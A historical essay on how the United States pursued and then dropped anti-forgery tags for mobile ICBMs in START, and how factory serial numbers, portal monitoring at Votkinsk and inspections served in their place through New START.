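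On April 18, 1991, the office of the Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered an end to work on the reflective tag. BDM had ten sets of equipment by then but had updated only two, and estimated it needed about six more months to finish the rest. The Defense Nuclear Agency put the equipment into storage. On October 1, 1991, Hal Undem, a Pacific Northwest scientist, wrote to Fuller to recommend putting the ultrasonic hardware on hold, possibly for good. The agency agreed and never built a version for the field.

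The two accounts may be compatible if the working group approved the designs for their resistance to forgery and left others to judge their reliability. The contractor's dated record is still the better evidence of how ready the designs were. The reflective tag was nearly usable, and the ultrasonic tag was a promising laboratory instrument. The treaty that Bush and Gorbachev signed on July 31, 1991, included neither.

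### Loop seals

The Defense Nuclear Agency also asked BDM for something simpler and cheaper. BDM came up with two seals. Each was a loop that an inspector could wrap around an object or thread through a fastening, such as one on a canister or on the lid of a pit used to cast rocket motors. The ends of the loop met in a clear plastic block containing a mixture of epoxy and reflective flakes, which gave each seal its own pattern.

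The first seal had a strong core inside a smooth tube, with a braid around it. These materials are difficult to join invisibly, so a cut and repair should be easy to see or feel. The inspector therefore needed access to the whole loop, or had to replace it at every visit. The seal met all its requirements in a field test, and by the time Hill and colleagues reported, the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory had not managed to open one without leaving evidence.

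The second was for places where an inspector could reach only the block. Its loop was an optical fiber. An instrument sent a pulse of light along the fiber and timed the faint reflections to locate any cut or splice. The inspector compared this trace with the one from the day the seal went on, and software could show the result as a red or green light.

Even the simple seal had manufacturing problems. *Tagging RDT&E Volume 2* (Alldredge, Hill and colleagues, 1994) reports that some of the molded blocks cracked at the corners when workers brushed on a bonding chemical before adding the epoxy. Baking the blocks for two hours at 276°F relieved the stress in the plastic. When BDM's contract ended in 1993, both seals went into storage with the reflective tag.

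### Designs that fell short

The laboratories tried many other ideas, and an early review concluded that no commercial device was secure enough. Fuller and Hill and colleagues between them give the main difficulty with each of these:

| Design and laboratory | What identified the item | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| STAR loop seal, Lawrence Livermore | Light leaking at random between glass fibers | Unreliable connectors and scanner; weaknesses in a security test |
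| Acoustic resonance, Los Alamos | The frequencies at which a missile vibrates | Readings changed when operators repositioned the sensors |
| Nonlinear junction tag, Idaho | Radio signals sent back by a network of diodes | Signature changed with temperature |
| Microvideography, Pacific Northwest | Magnified images of a printed label | Weathering; inspectors judged matches by eye |
| Plastic casts, Argonne | Surface detail under an electron microscope | Weathering |
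| Electronic chips, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge | A coded number | Hard to tie the chip to the missile; worries about spying |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred the STAR seal to the reflective tag because it went around the missile and did not have to be stuck to it. But BDM could not get enough good readings from the prototype to establish whether each seal was unique, and the Energy Department withdrew STAR in June 1991. Sandia was designing a rival, the Python seal, with 64 plastic fibers. BDM had only drawings of the two seals to compare, but it expected Python to do better in eight of the ten categories where it could distinguish between them.

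Acoustic resonance received the best test on real weapons. In July 1992, BDM and Los Alamos took more than 1,000 sets of readings from 16 Minuteman missiles and missile stages at an Air Force base in Utah. The readings were consistent as long as nobody touched the instrument, but when someone removed the sensors and put them back, the readings varied so much that analysts could not confidently tell one missile from another, or even one type from another. On average, readings from the same missile still matched best, and Los Alamos kept working on the method.

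A coded number on a chip, by contrast, is easy to read reliably, but someone might copy the number or move the chip to another missile. American intelligence agencies also worried that a chip could secretly collect information. Sandia's battery-powered version, the "buddy tag", attracted interest again decades later.

Most of these designs failed because their readings were not repeatable enough. A random feature needs a lot of fine detail to defeat a forger, and the inspector's equipment has to find the same detail again years later, in bad weather, with a different operator. The reflective tag gave more repeatable readings than the others, partly because its computer could correct for small errors in position.

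### An adversary with unlimited money

According to Fuller, the laboratories assumed that the other side would have an unlimited budget and great technical skill. It would also have long periods alone with its missiles, because no American would be there continuously, and it would know exactly how the tag worked. Fetter and Garwin had considered features that the owner would not know about, but the laboratories ruled out anything hidden. To be acceptable, a tag had to be impossible to copy and impossible to remove without damaging the missile.

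There are good arguments for being so strict. The owner would have the tag for years, and Tolk pointed out that a government's aims can change greatly during a long treaty. Tolk also thought an adversary might pay several million dollars to copy a single tag for some systems. At $3 million each, tags for 100 illegal missiles would cost $300 million, which a government already paying for 100 secret missiles might well accept.

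But a forged tag helps only a government that has built an extra missile without the monitors at Votkinsk or satellites detecting it. Suppose a government has an even chance of hiding the production and, independently, an even chance of getting its forgeries past inspectors. Its chance of doing both is one in four. A tag whose forgeries passed inspection half the time would fail the laboratories' test, but in this example it would still halve the government's chance of cheating undetected.

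The example treats each risk as separate, which makes weak tags look better than they are. If a forger finds a cheap method that works on every tag, all of them fail together and the inspectors may not find out. That is a strong reason to require random patterns, which force the forger to start again with each copy, but a weaker reason to assume that the forger has an unlimited budget. With no limit on what the forger could spend, the laboratories had no obvious point at which a tag was good enough. A budget tied to the price of an illegal missile would have given them a target. Fuller recalled that the laboratories judged resistance to tampering subjectively at first and put informal numbers on it only later.

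Tolk accepted that how secure a tag should be depends on its use. A fairly simple tag is enough for an item under constant and reliable supervision. If inspectors can take randomly chosen tags or seals home for analysis, that threat will deter most forgers.

BDM reasoned similarly about the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tens of thousands of tanks, guns and aircraft. In August 1991 it advised the Defense Nuclear Agency that tagging a large share of the weapons in service was impractical. It recommended recording manufacturers' serial numbers to track weapons through destruction or conversion, except for combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which it still wanted to tag.

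## How the START negotiators gave up tags, 1989–1991

When BDM gave that advice, American negotiators had already offered to leave tags out of START. Secretary of State James Baker made the offer on November 6, 1990, in a letter to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. Most of the letter was about a different dispute over which missile factories would have foreign monitors at their gates.

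### From a ban to a limit

Under Ronald Reagan, the United States wanted START to ban mobile ICBMs. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from one round of talks, the American negotiator Paul Nitze said Washington would reconsider if the two sides could solve the verification problem. He added that it made no sense to design a scheme that left the missiles too vulnerable to attack. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the decision records that in May 1988 Reagan directed his negotiators to give the Soviets details of an American scheme.

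The scheme relied on confining the missiles. In June 1989 Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the new president, George H. W. Bush, sent him a paper on the choices still open in START, attached to *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. According to the paper, truck-carried missiles would spend peacetime in areas of 25 square kilometers, which they could leave to disperse or to make journeys the owner had announced. Rail missiles would have small garrisons. Observers who can see every launcher in a small area at once can count them without telling them apart, so confinement would have partly served the purpose of tags. But a single SS-25 division patrolled at least 40,000 square kilometers, and American planners had their own doubts. Intelligence officials thought the areas would help if no more than about a tenth of the missiles were outside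 at once, but one American plan for basing the Midgetman might have put 30 percent outside.

Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, urged Bush to keep demanding a ban on mobile missiles until the Soviets had agreed to effective verification and Congress had firmly committed to American ones. If the United States accepted mobile missiles first, he wrote, it would lose all its leverage over verification. It might also end up with a treaty under which only the Soviet Union had such missiles and nobody could check how many, which he thought the Senate would never ratify. Scowcroft also recommended keeping the demand for the time being.

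### Trying out verification before the treaty

Bush announced on June 19, 1989, that he wanted the two countries to agree on some verification measures and begin using them as soon as possible, without waiting for the rest of START. His *Statement on the Resumption of the Soviet-United States Nuclear and Space Arms Negotiations* (1989) called verification perhaps the most complex issue left but did not list the measures. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Emphasize Verification Measures at New Missile Talks in Geneva* traced the emphasis to senators who suspected that Moscow might cheat on the INF Treaty. Ronald Lehman, director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the newspaper that the administration did not want a START treaty "dead on arrival on Capitol Hill."

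In the same year, American officials arranged to show the Soviet delegation Sandia's tag, the patch of plastic and reflective flakes. A demonstration suited Bush's approach because it would let Soviet officials see what Washington wanted to attach to their missiles without committing either side to using it.

Baker met Shevardnadze in Wyoming that September. They signed an agreement to experiment with ways of verifying each other's data on missile production and deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year*. The paper had reported a day earlier, in *Shevardnadze, Baker Clash on 3rd World Policy*, that officials called this "trial verification."

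Two days before the meeting, Baker had announced that the United States would drop its demand for a ban on mobile ICBMs if Congress funded American ones. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Changes Missile Stand in Negotiations* described this as an attempt to break the deadlock. Cheney had wanted two conditions, but Baker publicly attached only the one about funding. The administration still told Moscow that it would accept mobile missiles only with effective verification. The remaining argument was over what that verification had to include, and by 1990 much of the argument concerned factories.

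### Rocket motors or finished missiles

Solid-fuel missiles are built in two kinds of factory. At the first, workers pour propellant into a motor case and leave it to harden. First stages need a large pit or chamber for this, which limits where they can be made. The finished motors then go to a final assembly plant, where workers join the stages into a complete missile. Votkinsk, where Americans were already checking shipments under the INF Treaty, was a final assembly plant.

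The United States wanted portal monitoring at the motor plants. Suppose a motor plant ships 60 first stages in a year and the declared assembly plant produces 50 missiles. Monitors at the assembly plant would correctly count 50 missiles and have no reason to suspect anything. Monitors at the motor plant would count all 60 stages and could ask whether the other ten were in storage or had gone to a secret assembly shop.

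The Soviet Union wanted to keep the monitors at final assembly plants. Shevardnadze had told Baker he worried about how monitoring motor plants would affect Soviet programs. Americans had similar worries about their own plants. In the June 1989 paper that Scowcroft forwarded, some officials wanted monitors at every plant with pits big enough for a mobile missile's motor, which would have added three American sites and three to six Soviet ones. Others objected to the cost and to having more Soviet monitors in the United States. The Pentagon and the director of central intelligence opposed a related proposal for short-notice inspections of these plants. They feared that Soviet inspectors would learn about American missile production, large space boosters and intelligence programs at the same sites.

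The two sides moved toward agreement slowly. In April 1990 Yuri Nazarkin, the chief Soviet negotiator, told his American counterpart, Richard Burt, that Moscow was ready to work on portal monitoring but wanted reciprocity in any deal. Burt reported this to Baker in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*. In May, Shevardnadze told Baker that the two sides were close to agreeing on rules for operating mobile missiles but still differed over notifications. Baker replied that verification of road-mobile missiles was still unresolved and that experts should deal with monitoring, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that meeting.

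By early October, Burt reported progress on a package that included a limit of 250 non-deployed mobile ICBMs and "some form" of portal monitoring for all mobile ICBMs. The limit made monitoring the factories more important, since satellites could not count missiles in storage.

### Baker's letter of November 6, 1990

Baker proposed to split the difference according to how many warheads a missile carried. The text is in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1990), which asked the embassy in Moscow to deliver it quickly so that the Soviets could respond at a meeting two days later. Its main terms were as follows:

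- For mobile missiles with several warheads, and for silo versions of the same missiles, monitors would stand at the plants that made the first-stage motor. This covered the Soviet SS-24 and the American Peacekeeper.
- For mobile missiles with one warhead, such as the SS-25, monitors would stand at final assembly plants, as Moscow wanted.
- Other motor plants able to make the smallest first stage or other stage that counted under the rules for multiple-warhead mobile missiles would be open to mandatory inspections at short notice. Plants unable to make one would receive scheduled tours.
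- The two countries would have equal numbers of monitored sites when the treaty took effect.
- The United States would drop its proposal for "unique identifiers, or tags." The parties would identify motors by existing factory markings or by some other means they agreed on.

The number of warheads on each missile explains the split. Fifty hidden SS-25s would add 50 warheads to the Soviet force, while fifty hidden SS-24s would add 500, nearly half of the 1,100 the treaty would allow on mobile ICBMs. Bush had tried to remove this danger in March 1990 by proposing that START eliminate mobile missiles with multiple warheads, according to the State Department's *Preface* to its published START documents. Baker's letter treated those missiles as permitted.

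Baker also offered Moscow a way to avoid motor-plant monitoring. Shevardnadze had told him that the Soviet Union would stop making rail-mobile SS-24s in January. If it also stopped making the silo version by the time START took effect, no motor plant would need permanent monitors unless production resumed. The United States would accept monitors at the Peacekeeper's first-stage plant, although it had not yet tested any ICBM in a mobile mode.

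James Timbie, a State Department arms control official, drafted Baker's letter, and officials at the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs of Staff cleared it before it went out. Several parts of the government, including the military leadership whose missiles would have carried the tags, had therefore approved the offer to drop them.

### The bargain at Houston

The Soviets did not accept the split. Later in November, Burt told Baker that they refused even to consider monitors at rocket-motor plants. He added that if the United States insisted on tight control over Soviet motor production, it would probably have to offer something equally intrusive in return, such as inspections of the B-2 stealth bomber. Burt had heard that the American military chiefs would rather have no treaty than accept B-2 inspections. The Soviets said there would be no treaty without them.

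Baker and Shevardnadze met in Houston and Washington between December 7 and 12 to discuss a package that included portal monitoring, bombers, heavy missile silos, the weight missiles could carry, and the radio data missiles send during test flights. Afterward, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1990) told American negotiators to make clear that no inspections would cover the B-2. In *Letter From Soviet Foreign Minister Shevardnadze to Secretary of State Baker*, which a Soviet official delivered on December 31, Shevardnadze said he regarded the portal-monitoring and bomber issues as "definitively agreed."

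The signed treaty allowed the United States to station monitors at the final assembly plants for both Soviet mobile missiles, Votkinsk for the SS-25 and Pavlograd, in Ukraine, for the SS-24. Soviet monitors could go to the plant at Promontory, Utah, that made the Peacekeeper's first stage. The Soviet Union had therefore kept Americans away from its motor plants, even for the SS-24. Baker's demand for short-notice inspections of other motor plants also failed. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991), which reports the last negotiating session, includes a joint statement that exempts from suspect-site inspection any facility, or part of one, involved in making solid rocket motors.

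This looks like a trade in which each side protected what it most wanted to hide, the Soviets their motor plants and the Americans their B-2. But Shevardnadze did not state in his letter who gave up what. State Department historians found no records of the START conversations in Houston, according to the source notes in *Chapter 6, June–December 1990*.

### Why Washington let tags go

Fuller, who managed the Energy Department's tag program at the time, later wrote that he did not know the government's negotiating strategy. The best-documented reason for dropping tags is the one Baker gave Shevardnadze, that it would "substantially simplify" the conclusion of START. This would be weak evidence by itself, because negotiators have good reason to describe a concession as helpful, but Burt described the same pressure to finish the treaty in a private memorandum. More than thirty issues still needed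 decisions at higher levels in Washington, where the approval process had taken over ten weeks to consider one straightforward definition of a heavy bomber. Burt feared that war in the Persian Gulf or turmoil in the Soviet Union would make it impossible to finish the treaty if the two sides did not sign it in January.

Tags would have added a good deal to that workload. The parties would have had to settle who made the tags, how the owner could examine them, when inspectors could read them and what should happen if a reading failed. The contractor had not collected the technical requirements into one document until that October. Fetter and Garwin had warned in 1989 that tags could delay an agreement in this way.

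Baker also presented the offer as part of a trade, since the United States would drop tags "under this approach," meaning his compromise on portal monitoring. If this was a trade, Washington made a poor bargain, because it did not get monitors at the SS-24's motor plant and the signed treaty still had no tags. Had Washington valued tags highly, it would have had good reason to ask for them again once the Soviets had refused its terms. It may have received something else for them in the December package, but it seems more likely that by November American officials valued tags less than almost anything else under negotiation. Burt's list of the three disputes that only ministers could settle did not include tags.

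Portal monitoring could not fully replace tags, because counting the missiles that left Votkinsk would not help an inspector at a base recognize a missile built at a secret plant.

Doubts about the technology would fit the timing of the American offer to give up tags. When Baker wrote, the Pentagon-led working group had not approved any tag for START. Sandia's tag had its first field test that same month, and the equipment too often rejected genuine tags. According to Fuller, the group approved its two designs only in 1991 or 1992, too late to influence the offer.

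Although the technology was unfinished, the negotiators could have written in a right to use tags and left the design for later. OTA had proposed something close to this in 1990, when it suggested that the treaty allow better tags to be adopted over time. The negotiators left other unfinished matters to a joint commission that would meet after signature. According to the State Department record of the final session, these included the procedures for confirming the weight of a new type of missile and the use of chartered flights to bring in inspectors and their equipment. Doubts about the tags probably made them easier to drop, but they don't explain why the United States also gave up the right to use them.

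Another possibility is that American officials did not want Soviet inspectors near their own missiles. They felt strongly about the B-2 and the motor plants, and American intelligence agencies worried that an electronic tag could be used to spy on the weapon carrying it. This suggests that some officials would have welcomed a treaty without tags, but none of it is direct evidence about the November decision. Baker's offer concerned a treaty in which tags would have gone mainly on mobile missiles. The United States had none in service, while the Soviet Union had more than 200 and so would have borne most of the intrusion, at least at first.

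Baker's letter shows that Washington itself offered to drop tags, when it did so and what it proposed to use instead, but not whether the Soviets had demanded the concession. Baker mentions Soviet concerns about monitors at motor plants but attributes no view on tags to the Soviets. They may have opposed tags in Geneva, or they may have said little because the Americans had never shown them a finished device.

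### How factory numbers took over the name

In Baker's letter, "unique identifiers" and "tags" meant the same thing, and factory markings were the alternative. Sandia National Laboratories used "unique identifiers" in the same way in *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*, a booklet about its work, where the heading "Unique Identifiers for Monitoring Treaty-limited Items" introduces tagging methods.

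The treaty that Bush and Gorbachev signed in 1991, less than nine months after the letter, used "unique identifier" for the owner's own production number, which replaced the tags that the United States had given up. American demands in 1990 had used the same term for the tags themselves, so someone who finds it in both the demands and the treaty could easily conclude that the United States got its tags.

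A factory number still had one physical advantage over a number on a removable part. In another joint statement at the final session, the two sides noted that both made the stages of their mobile missiles by casting the propellant directly into the motor case, where it hardened and could not be removed intact. Each side promised to tell the other if it began using removable fuel cartridges or a similar method. The State Department text shows that the negotiators were thinking about how to destroy old missiles, but casting the propellant in place also makes a number on the motor case more useful. If the propellant could be removed intact, an owner could refill the same numbered case. Because it can't, each new motor needs a new case, with either a new number or a false one.

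## Factory numbers on mobile missiles under START, 1991–2009

START's main text, in the State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, has one sentence about unique identifiers, which requires every mobile ICBM to have one "to aid verification." Annex 6 to the treaty's Inspection Protocol, in the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, gives the details in about two pages. Some missiles had to have a number on the motor case, but those that the Soviet Union already kept in canisters needed one only on the canister.

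### What Annex 6 required

Under Annex 6, a unique identifier is an alphanumeric production number, or a copy of that number. No two missiles may have the same identifier. The inspected party applies it using its own technology.

According to *START I*, the American government's article-by-article legal analysis of the treaty, the unique identifier was the serial number that the factory normally used. Soviet negotiators said that their identifier might be part of a longer number and that they would cover the rest. The treaty allowed this as long as inspectors could read the identifier. At one point the analysis calls the number a "tag," so even American officials did not always distinguish between tags and identifiers.

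START required factory numbers only on ICBMs of mobile types, wherever a particular missile was based. SS-24s in silos needed them, as did American Peacekeepers, which the United States had declared a mobile type. Other missiles had no identifiers under the treaty. An American statement in the records of the Department of Defense allowed inspectors to tell the first stages of two silo missiles, the Minuteman II and Minuteman III, apart by decals that identified the type of missile but not the individual one.

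The place for the number depended on how the owner kept the missile and when it was built:

| Missile | Where the owner put the number | What inspectors could read |
|---|---|---|
| In a canister, already built when the treaty was signed | Canister | Canister |
| In a canister, left the factory after signature | Canister and first stage | Canister, and sometimes the first stage |
| Kept without a canister | First stage | First stage |

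For the newer missiles in canisters, the owner had to report the numbers in pairs, with exactly one first-stage number for each canister number. Inspectors could read the first-stage number only when it was visible from outside the closed canister or when the owner had taken the missile out to destroy it. The owner could not change the numbers later.

The older missiles had no such pair because Soviet negotiators said they were not very certain which first-stage number was in which canister, and that opening every canister to check would be an unacceptable burden. Whether or not the records were that poor, almost the whole Soviet mobile force entered the treaty with nothing on record to connect a canister to the missile inside.

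Inspectors could read numbers during visits to bases and other declared sites, after exercises, when the owner destroyed missiles, and at the factory gate. Annex 6, which lists these occasions, does not include the separate inspections at which they counted a missile's warheads. Inspectors could not read the number of a missile in a silo, because that would have required lifting the missile out. They also could not read the number of a missile on a truck that was unable to return to base for reasons outside the owner's control, if the owner had given them the truck's coordinates instead.

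The inspected party's escort chose where the inspector stood to read the number, but the inspector had to be able to read it accurately from there. If the original number was out of sight, the owner had to copy it onto a part of the canister or first stage that inspectors could see. This was a practical problem on the Soviet missile trains because the rail car completely enclosed the canister.

### Limits on spare missiles and where to keep them

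START restricted where mobile missiles could go and required each side to report changes to the other, so that inspectors would have something to check the factory numbers against.

Road-mobile missiles on operational launchers had to be based in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. American officials had proposed areas five times that size in 1989. The launchers could leave for routine movements, but had to stay within a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers unless they were relocating or dispersing for operational reasons. The shelters in a restricted area could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared there.

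Each side could also have up to 250 non-deployed mobile ICBMs, including no more than 125 for rail launchers. The Soviet note from about 1990 lists 267 mobile missiles in service, so Moscow could have kept nearly one spare for each. But each side could keep no more than two spares of each type at a base's maintenance facility. Storage and repair sites had to be at least 100 kilometers from any area where launchers for the same type of missile operated, and a missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit. The treaty also banned equipment for reloading launchers rapidly.

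Under START, a canister counted as containing a missile from the day it first left the plant that had filled it until someone launched the missile or removed it for destruction, so an owner could not lower its total by claiming that a canister was empty. At bases, test ranges and destruction sites, inspectors could look inside any canister that the owner said was empty, but at all other inspectable sites every canister counted as full.

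### From the factory gate to destruction

Imagine an SS-25 that leaves Votkinsk after START takes effect. Its canister has the number K-417 and its first stage has the number S-902.

A Russian escort tells the American monitors that the missile is coming at least 30 minutes before it reaches the plant gate, and must give them its identifiers before it leaves. The monitors read K-417 on the canister. Russia must separately report the new missile's identifiers to the United States within five days of production, and the missile starts to count toward the treaty's limits when it leaves the plant. If the number on the canister differs from the one the escort gave, someone made a mistake or is hiding a substitution. If K-417 already belongs to another missile in the treaty database, Russia has broken the rule against repeating numbers. The monitors also build their own list of every missile that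 has left the plant, which they can compare with Russia's.

The missile goes into storage on its way to a base and is later loaded onto a launcher. Each time its database entry changes, Russia sends a notification with the new location, the date and the identifier, according to the Notification Protocol text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The messages go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that keep the two governments in constant contact, and the receiving side must acknowledge each one within an hour. If inspectors later find missile K-417 at a base when the database lists it in storage, either Russia has failed to report a move or two missiles have that number.

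American inspectors arrived at short notice and named the base they wanted to see. Starting an hour later, nothing big enough to be or hold a missile could leave the sites covered by the inspection. The base had 24 hours to bring its launchers back to their restricted areas. In a routine inspection, the Americans chose one restricted area and could also visit the maintenance facility. They counted the missiles and read their numbers. An unknown number suggested an undeclared missile, although it could also be a clerical error. A known number from another base suggested an unreported move or a duplicate.

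Inspectors could make at most two routine visits to a base each year. At a base with four restricted areas, two visits to different areas covered only half of them. Inspectors had wider access after a large exercise in which missiles left their bases. They could then visit up to 40 percent of the bases that took part, or one base if that was more, and inspect every restricted area there. They had to name those bases within 48 hours of the notice that the exercise was over. At each base, they checked that the missiles present, plus any that had not yet returned, did not exceed the declared number.

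Russia announces the date and place of the missile's destruction at least 30 days in advance and removes the warheads before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors measure the missile or its canister and read the number K-417. If the missile is taken out of its canister, they can also read the number on the first stage, which should be S-902. A different number would mean that someone had changed the missile or its number since it left the factory.

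The inspectors then watch the destruction, through binoculars if it involves burning or explosives. The owner must burn or blow up the stages unless it has first liquefied and removed all the solid fuel. It must also crush, cut up or explode the motor cases and destroy the canister. Russia then reports the change, and the missile no longer counts. If another inspector reads K-417 at a base a year later, there must have been two canisters with that number.

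A missile can also leave the database when its owner launches it in a test. The other side then has no right to inspect the destruction of the leftover canister, and the two countries agreed that they could refurbish such canisters. The number on a reused canister would therefore not reliably identify the missile inside unless the owner reported the new first stage correctly.

### Swapped missiles and copied numbers

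None of these readings proved which missile was in a closed canister. At a base, inspectors could measure a canister that the owner said was full, but could not inspect it further. The owner could also put the same number on two canisters. Inspectors had no secret feature to check, and the treaty already required owners to copy numbers that were hard to see.

If Russia replaced the missile in canister K-417 with one it had built secretly, the canister would still have the right number, but Russia could fire only one missile from it. The removed missile would need another canister, which would itself count as a missile under the treaty. The swap would therefore not add to the usable force, though it could get an illegal missile into a declared repair plant or test range, as Fetter and Garwin had feared.

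Inspectors could detect this kind of swap from the first-stage number when the missile was destroyed. But the owner chose which missiles to destroy, so it could keep swapped ones away from the inspection most likely to expose them. The treaty also did not always require the owner to remove a missile from its canister before destruction began. According to *START I*, Soviet negotiators had cited the danger of removing missiles and had insisted on principle that the canister was an inseparable part of the missile.

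Pairing the numbers also did not protect against a complete copy. A secret factory could put S-902 on another first stage, load it into another canister and mark that canister K-417. If the copy was at a different base, inspectors could expose it with one reading, because the database would show K-417 somewhere else. A careful cheater would keep both missiles near the same base and make sure inspectors saw only one at a time.

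Copying the numbers would make them useless against hot bunking, which OTA had hoped tags would deter. A country could keep nine declared missiles in a restricted area and hide a tenth in the forest with a number copied from one of the nine. Whenever the tenth missile came in, the one with the same number would go out, so inspectors would count nine missiles and read nine correct numbers. To expose the cheating, they would have to find both missiles during the same visit or catch one of them where it should not be.

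The numbers would still make cheating harder, because the tenth missile could not stand in for whichever one was away unless the government changed its number each time. But changing the number would be only an inconvenience for a government that was already hiding a nuclear missile.

### What the monitors at Votkinsk could add

The best protection against a copied number was making a second missile hard to build. At Votkinsk, every missile still had to leave through the monitored portal. START allowed the plant two other road exits, which the Americans could also watch, and four pedestrian exits too narrow for a missile. The Americans could put cameras around the entire perimeter. If a second K-417 left through the portal, the monitors would see a number they had already recorded.

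START's equipment list did not include an X-ray system like the INF Treaty's CargoScan. Inspectors had less need for one under START, because they were counting missiles, not looking for a smaller banned type inside a larger permitted one. If Russia shipped an empty canister and declared it full, the canister would count toward Russia's own limit. If Russia later filled it with a secretly built missile, the total would still be correct.

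Monitors at one factory could not see missiles that came from somewhere else. START partly addressed this by restricting the movement of first-stage motors. Owners could keep them only at declared production, storage, testing and assembly sites. Motors with nozzles attached, which were closer to finished first stages, could be only at a missile assembly plant or a motor test site. They could leave the assembly plant only in a few permitted cases, as part of a completed first stage or missile.

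At monitored plants that made mobile missiles with several warheads, monitors could also inspect up to five smaller containers or vehicles a year to check that no such motors were leaving. This was another stricter rule for missiles with several warheads, so it covered Pavlograd, which made the SS-24, but not the SS-25 line at Votkinsk.

Each side could also visit certain listed factories at short notice to check for secret assembly. But these visits did not cover solid-motor production, so a government could still divert first stages to a secret workshop before any monitor had counted them. Monitors at the factory gate also could not count SS-25s that had left before the Americans first arrived under the INF Treaty. To find both kinds of hidden missile, the United States still depended on satellites and other intelligence.

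Portal monitoring was the strongest check on missiles from the declared factory. The factory number helped inspectors follow each of those missiles afterward, but it was little help against a missile built at a secret factory and marked with a copied number. Pairing it with a number on the first stage made secret swaps riskier but did not make either number harder to forge.

### The rules in practice, 1994–2009

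START took effect in December 1994, more than three years after Bush and Gorbachev signed it. The Soviet Union had broken up in the meantime, leaving its long-range weapons in four countries. The State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1* names Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as the parties. They used the commission to settle questions about how to carry out the treaty.

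Within 30 days, the owners had to report the identifiers of all the mobile missiles that existed when the treaty was signed. Inspectors could begin checking the first declarations 45 days after the treaty took effect and had another 120 days to do so. Routine inspections followed, limited to 15 a year, including visits to look for secret assembly. At that rate, each side could have carried out at most a little over 200 by the time START expired in December 2009.

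The State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists a flashlight, a compass, a pocket calculator, radiation badges and a roll of tape that shows tampering for each American inspector. The team also had measuring tapes, cameras, satellite navigation receivers and neutron detectors. None of the portable equipment on the list was for authenticating a number. Inspectors read the numbers by eye, although the Energy Department's program had spent $30 million on tags.

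Much of the work consisted of exchanging data. The Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*, a Russian retrospective on the treaty, lists 152 types of notification, 16 types of inspection, and a full data exchange every six months. An inspector who found an unexpected number could not declare a violation on the spot. The inspection report could contain only facts, and the inspector's government decided later what they meant.

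Several surviving statements from the commission concern mobile missiles, and they show some of the difficulties that inspectors had at close range:

- The United States and Russia disagreed about measuring SS-25 canisters on their launchers. In a statement published by the Department of Defense, the United States agreed to measure one canister on a road-mobile launcher each year, along with one of each variant. It did so without giving up its view of its legal rights. Measurements helped to confirm the type of missile in a canister, so limiting them left inspectors more dependent on what the owner had declared.
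- Counting warheads on the SS-25 also needed attention. The Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) records that Russia had held a demonstration for the Americans at a missile base to help confirm that the missile carried no more warheads than the treaty allowed.
- In November 2005, the parties dealt with the appearance of SS-25 first stages after destruction had begun. A joint statement, in an American cable published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, explains that burning out the fuel without the nozzle attached could also burn away the ends of the motor case. Inspectors might find stages in this condition at a destruction site.

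These disputes were about measurements, warheads and burned motor cases, not about reading serial numbers. This is consistent with how easy it was for inspectors to read a visible number and compare it with a list. The lack of disputes over serial numbers is weak evidence that nobody copied one, because a successful copy would have caused no dispute.

The commission also changed some procedures. According to a Department of Defense list, Agreement 40 amended the equipment rules, Agreement 43 covered simultaneous monitoring at Votkinsk under START and the INF Treaty, and Agreement 44 dealt with destroying mobile missiles in phases. Inspectors might then see an intact missile on one visit and only part of it on another. A first-stage number could help show that it was the same missile, if the number was still legible after the fire.

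Portal monitoring had to end within a year of the owner's notice that a plant had stopped making mobile missiles or their first stages. If production stopped before May 31, 1994, however, the monitors could stay until May 31, 1995. Votkinsk continued production under American observation, including of the SS-25's successor, the Topol-M.

Some Russian politicians resented the American inspectors at Votkinsk. According to the Luxembourg Forum, the party leader Sergei Mironov said he felt national humiliation when he saw them there, and Anatoly Serdyukov, a defense minister, called START "treacherous." The retrospective counters that Russian inspectors visited Magna, Utah, under the same conditions, but Magna was the INF site. Under START, Russian monitors could instead go to Promontory, to watch for a missile that the United States had never deployed in mobile form. The Americans at Votkinsk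 were watching the missiles on which Russia's mobile force depended, and Russia wanted the Americans to leave by the time START expired.

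## New START numbers every missile and bomber, 2009–2011

The last American monitors left the Votkinsk missile plant on December 4, 2009, the day before START expired. They numbered 20, according to AFP's *US inspectors quit Russia missile plant as treaty ends* (2009), and Americans had watched the plant's gates for more than two decades, at first under the INF Treaty. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the replacement treaty, New START, on April 8, 2010. It required a number on every long-range missile and heavy bomber, but neither side could station monitors at the other's factories.

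### Who gave up Votkinsk

Russia objected that the monitoring had become one-sided. The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* reported that Moscow insisted on having no foreign monitors on its territory. The United States could watch all of Russia's new missiles leave the factory, but Russia had kept no monitors in the United States since leaving Magna, Utah, more than eight years earlier. The United States was also not building new long-range missiles for Russian monitors to count. In RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009), a source close to the talks confirmed that Russia wanted no monitoring of missile factories in the new treaty.

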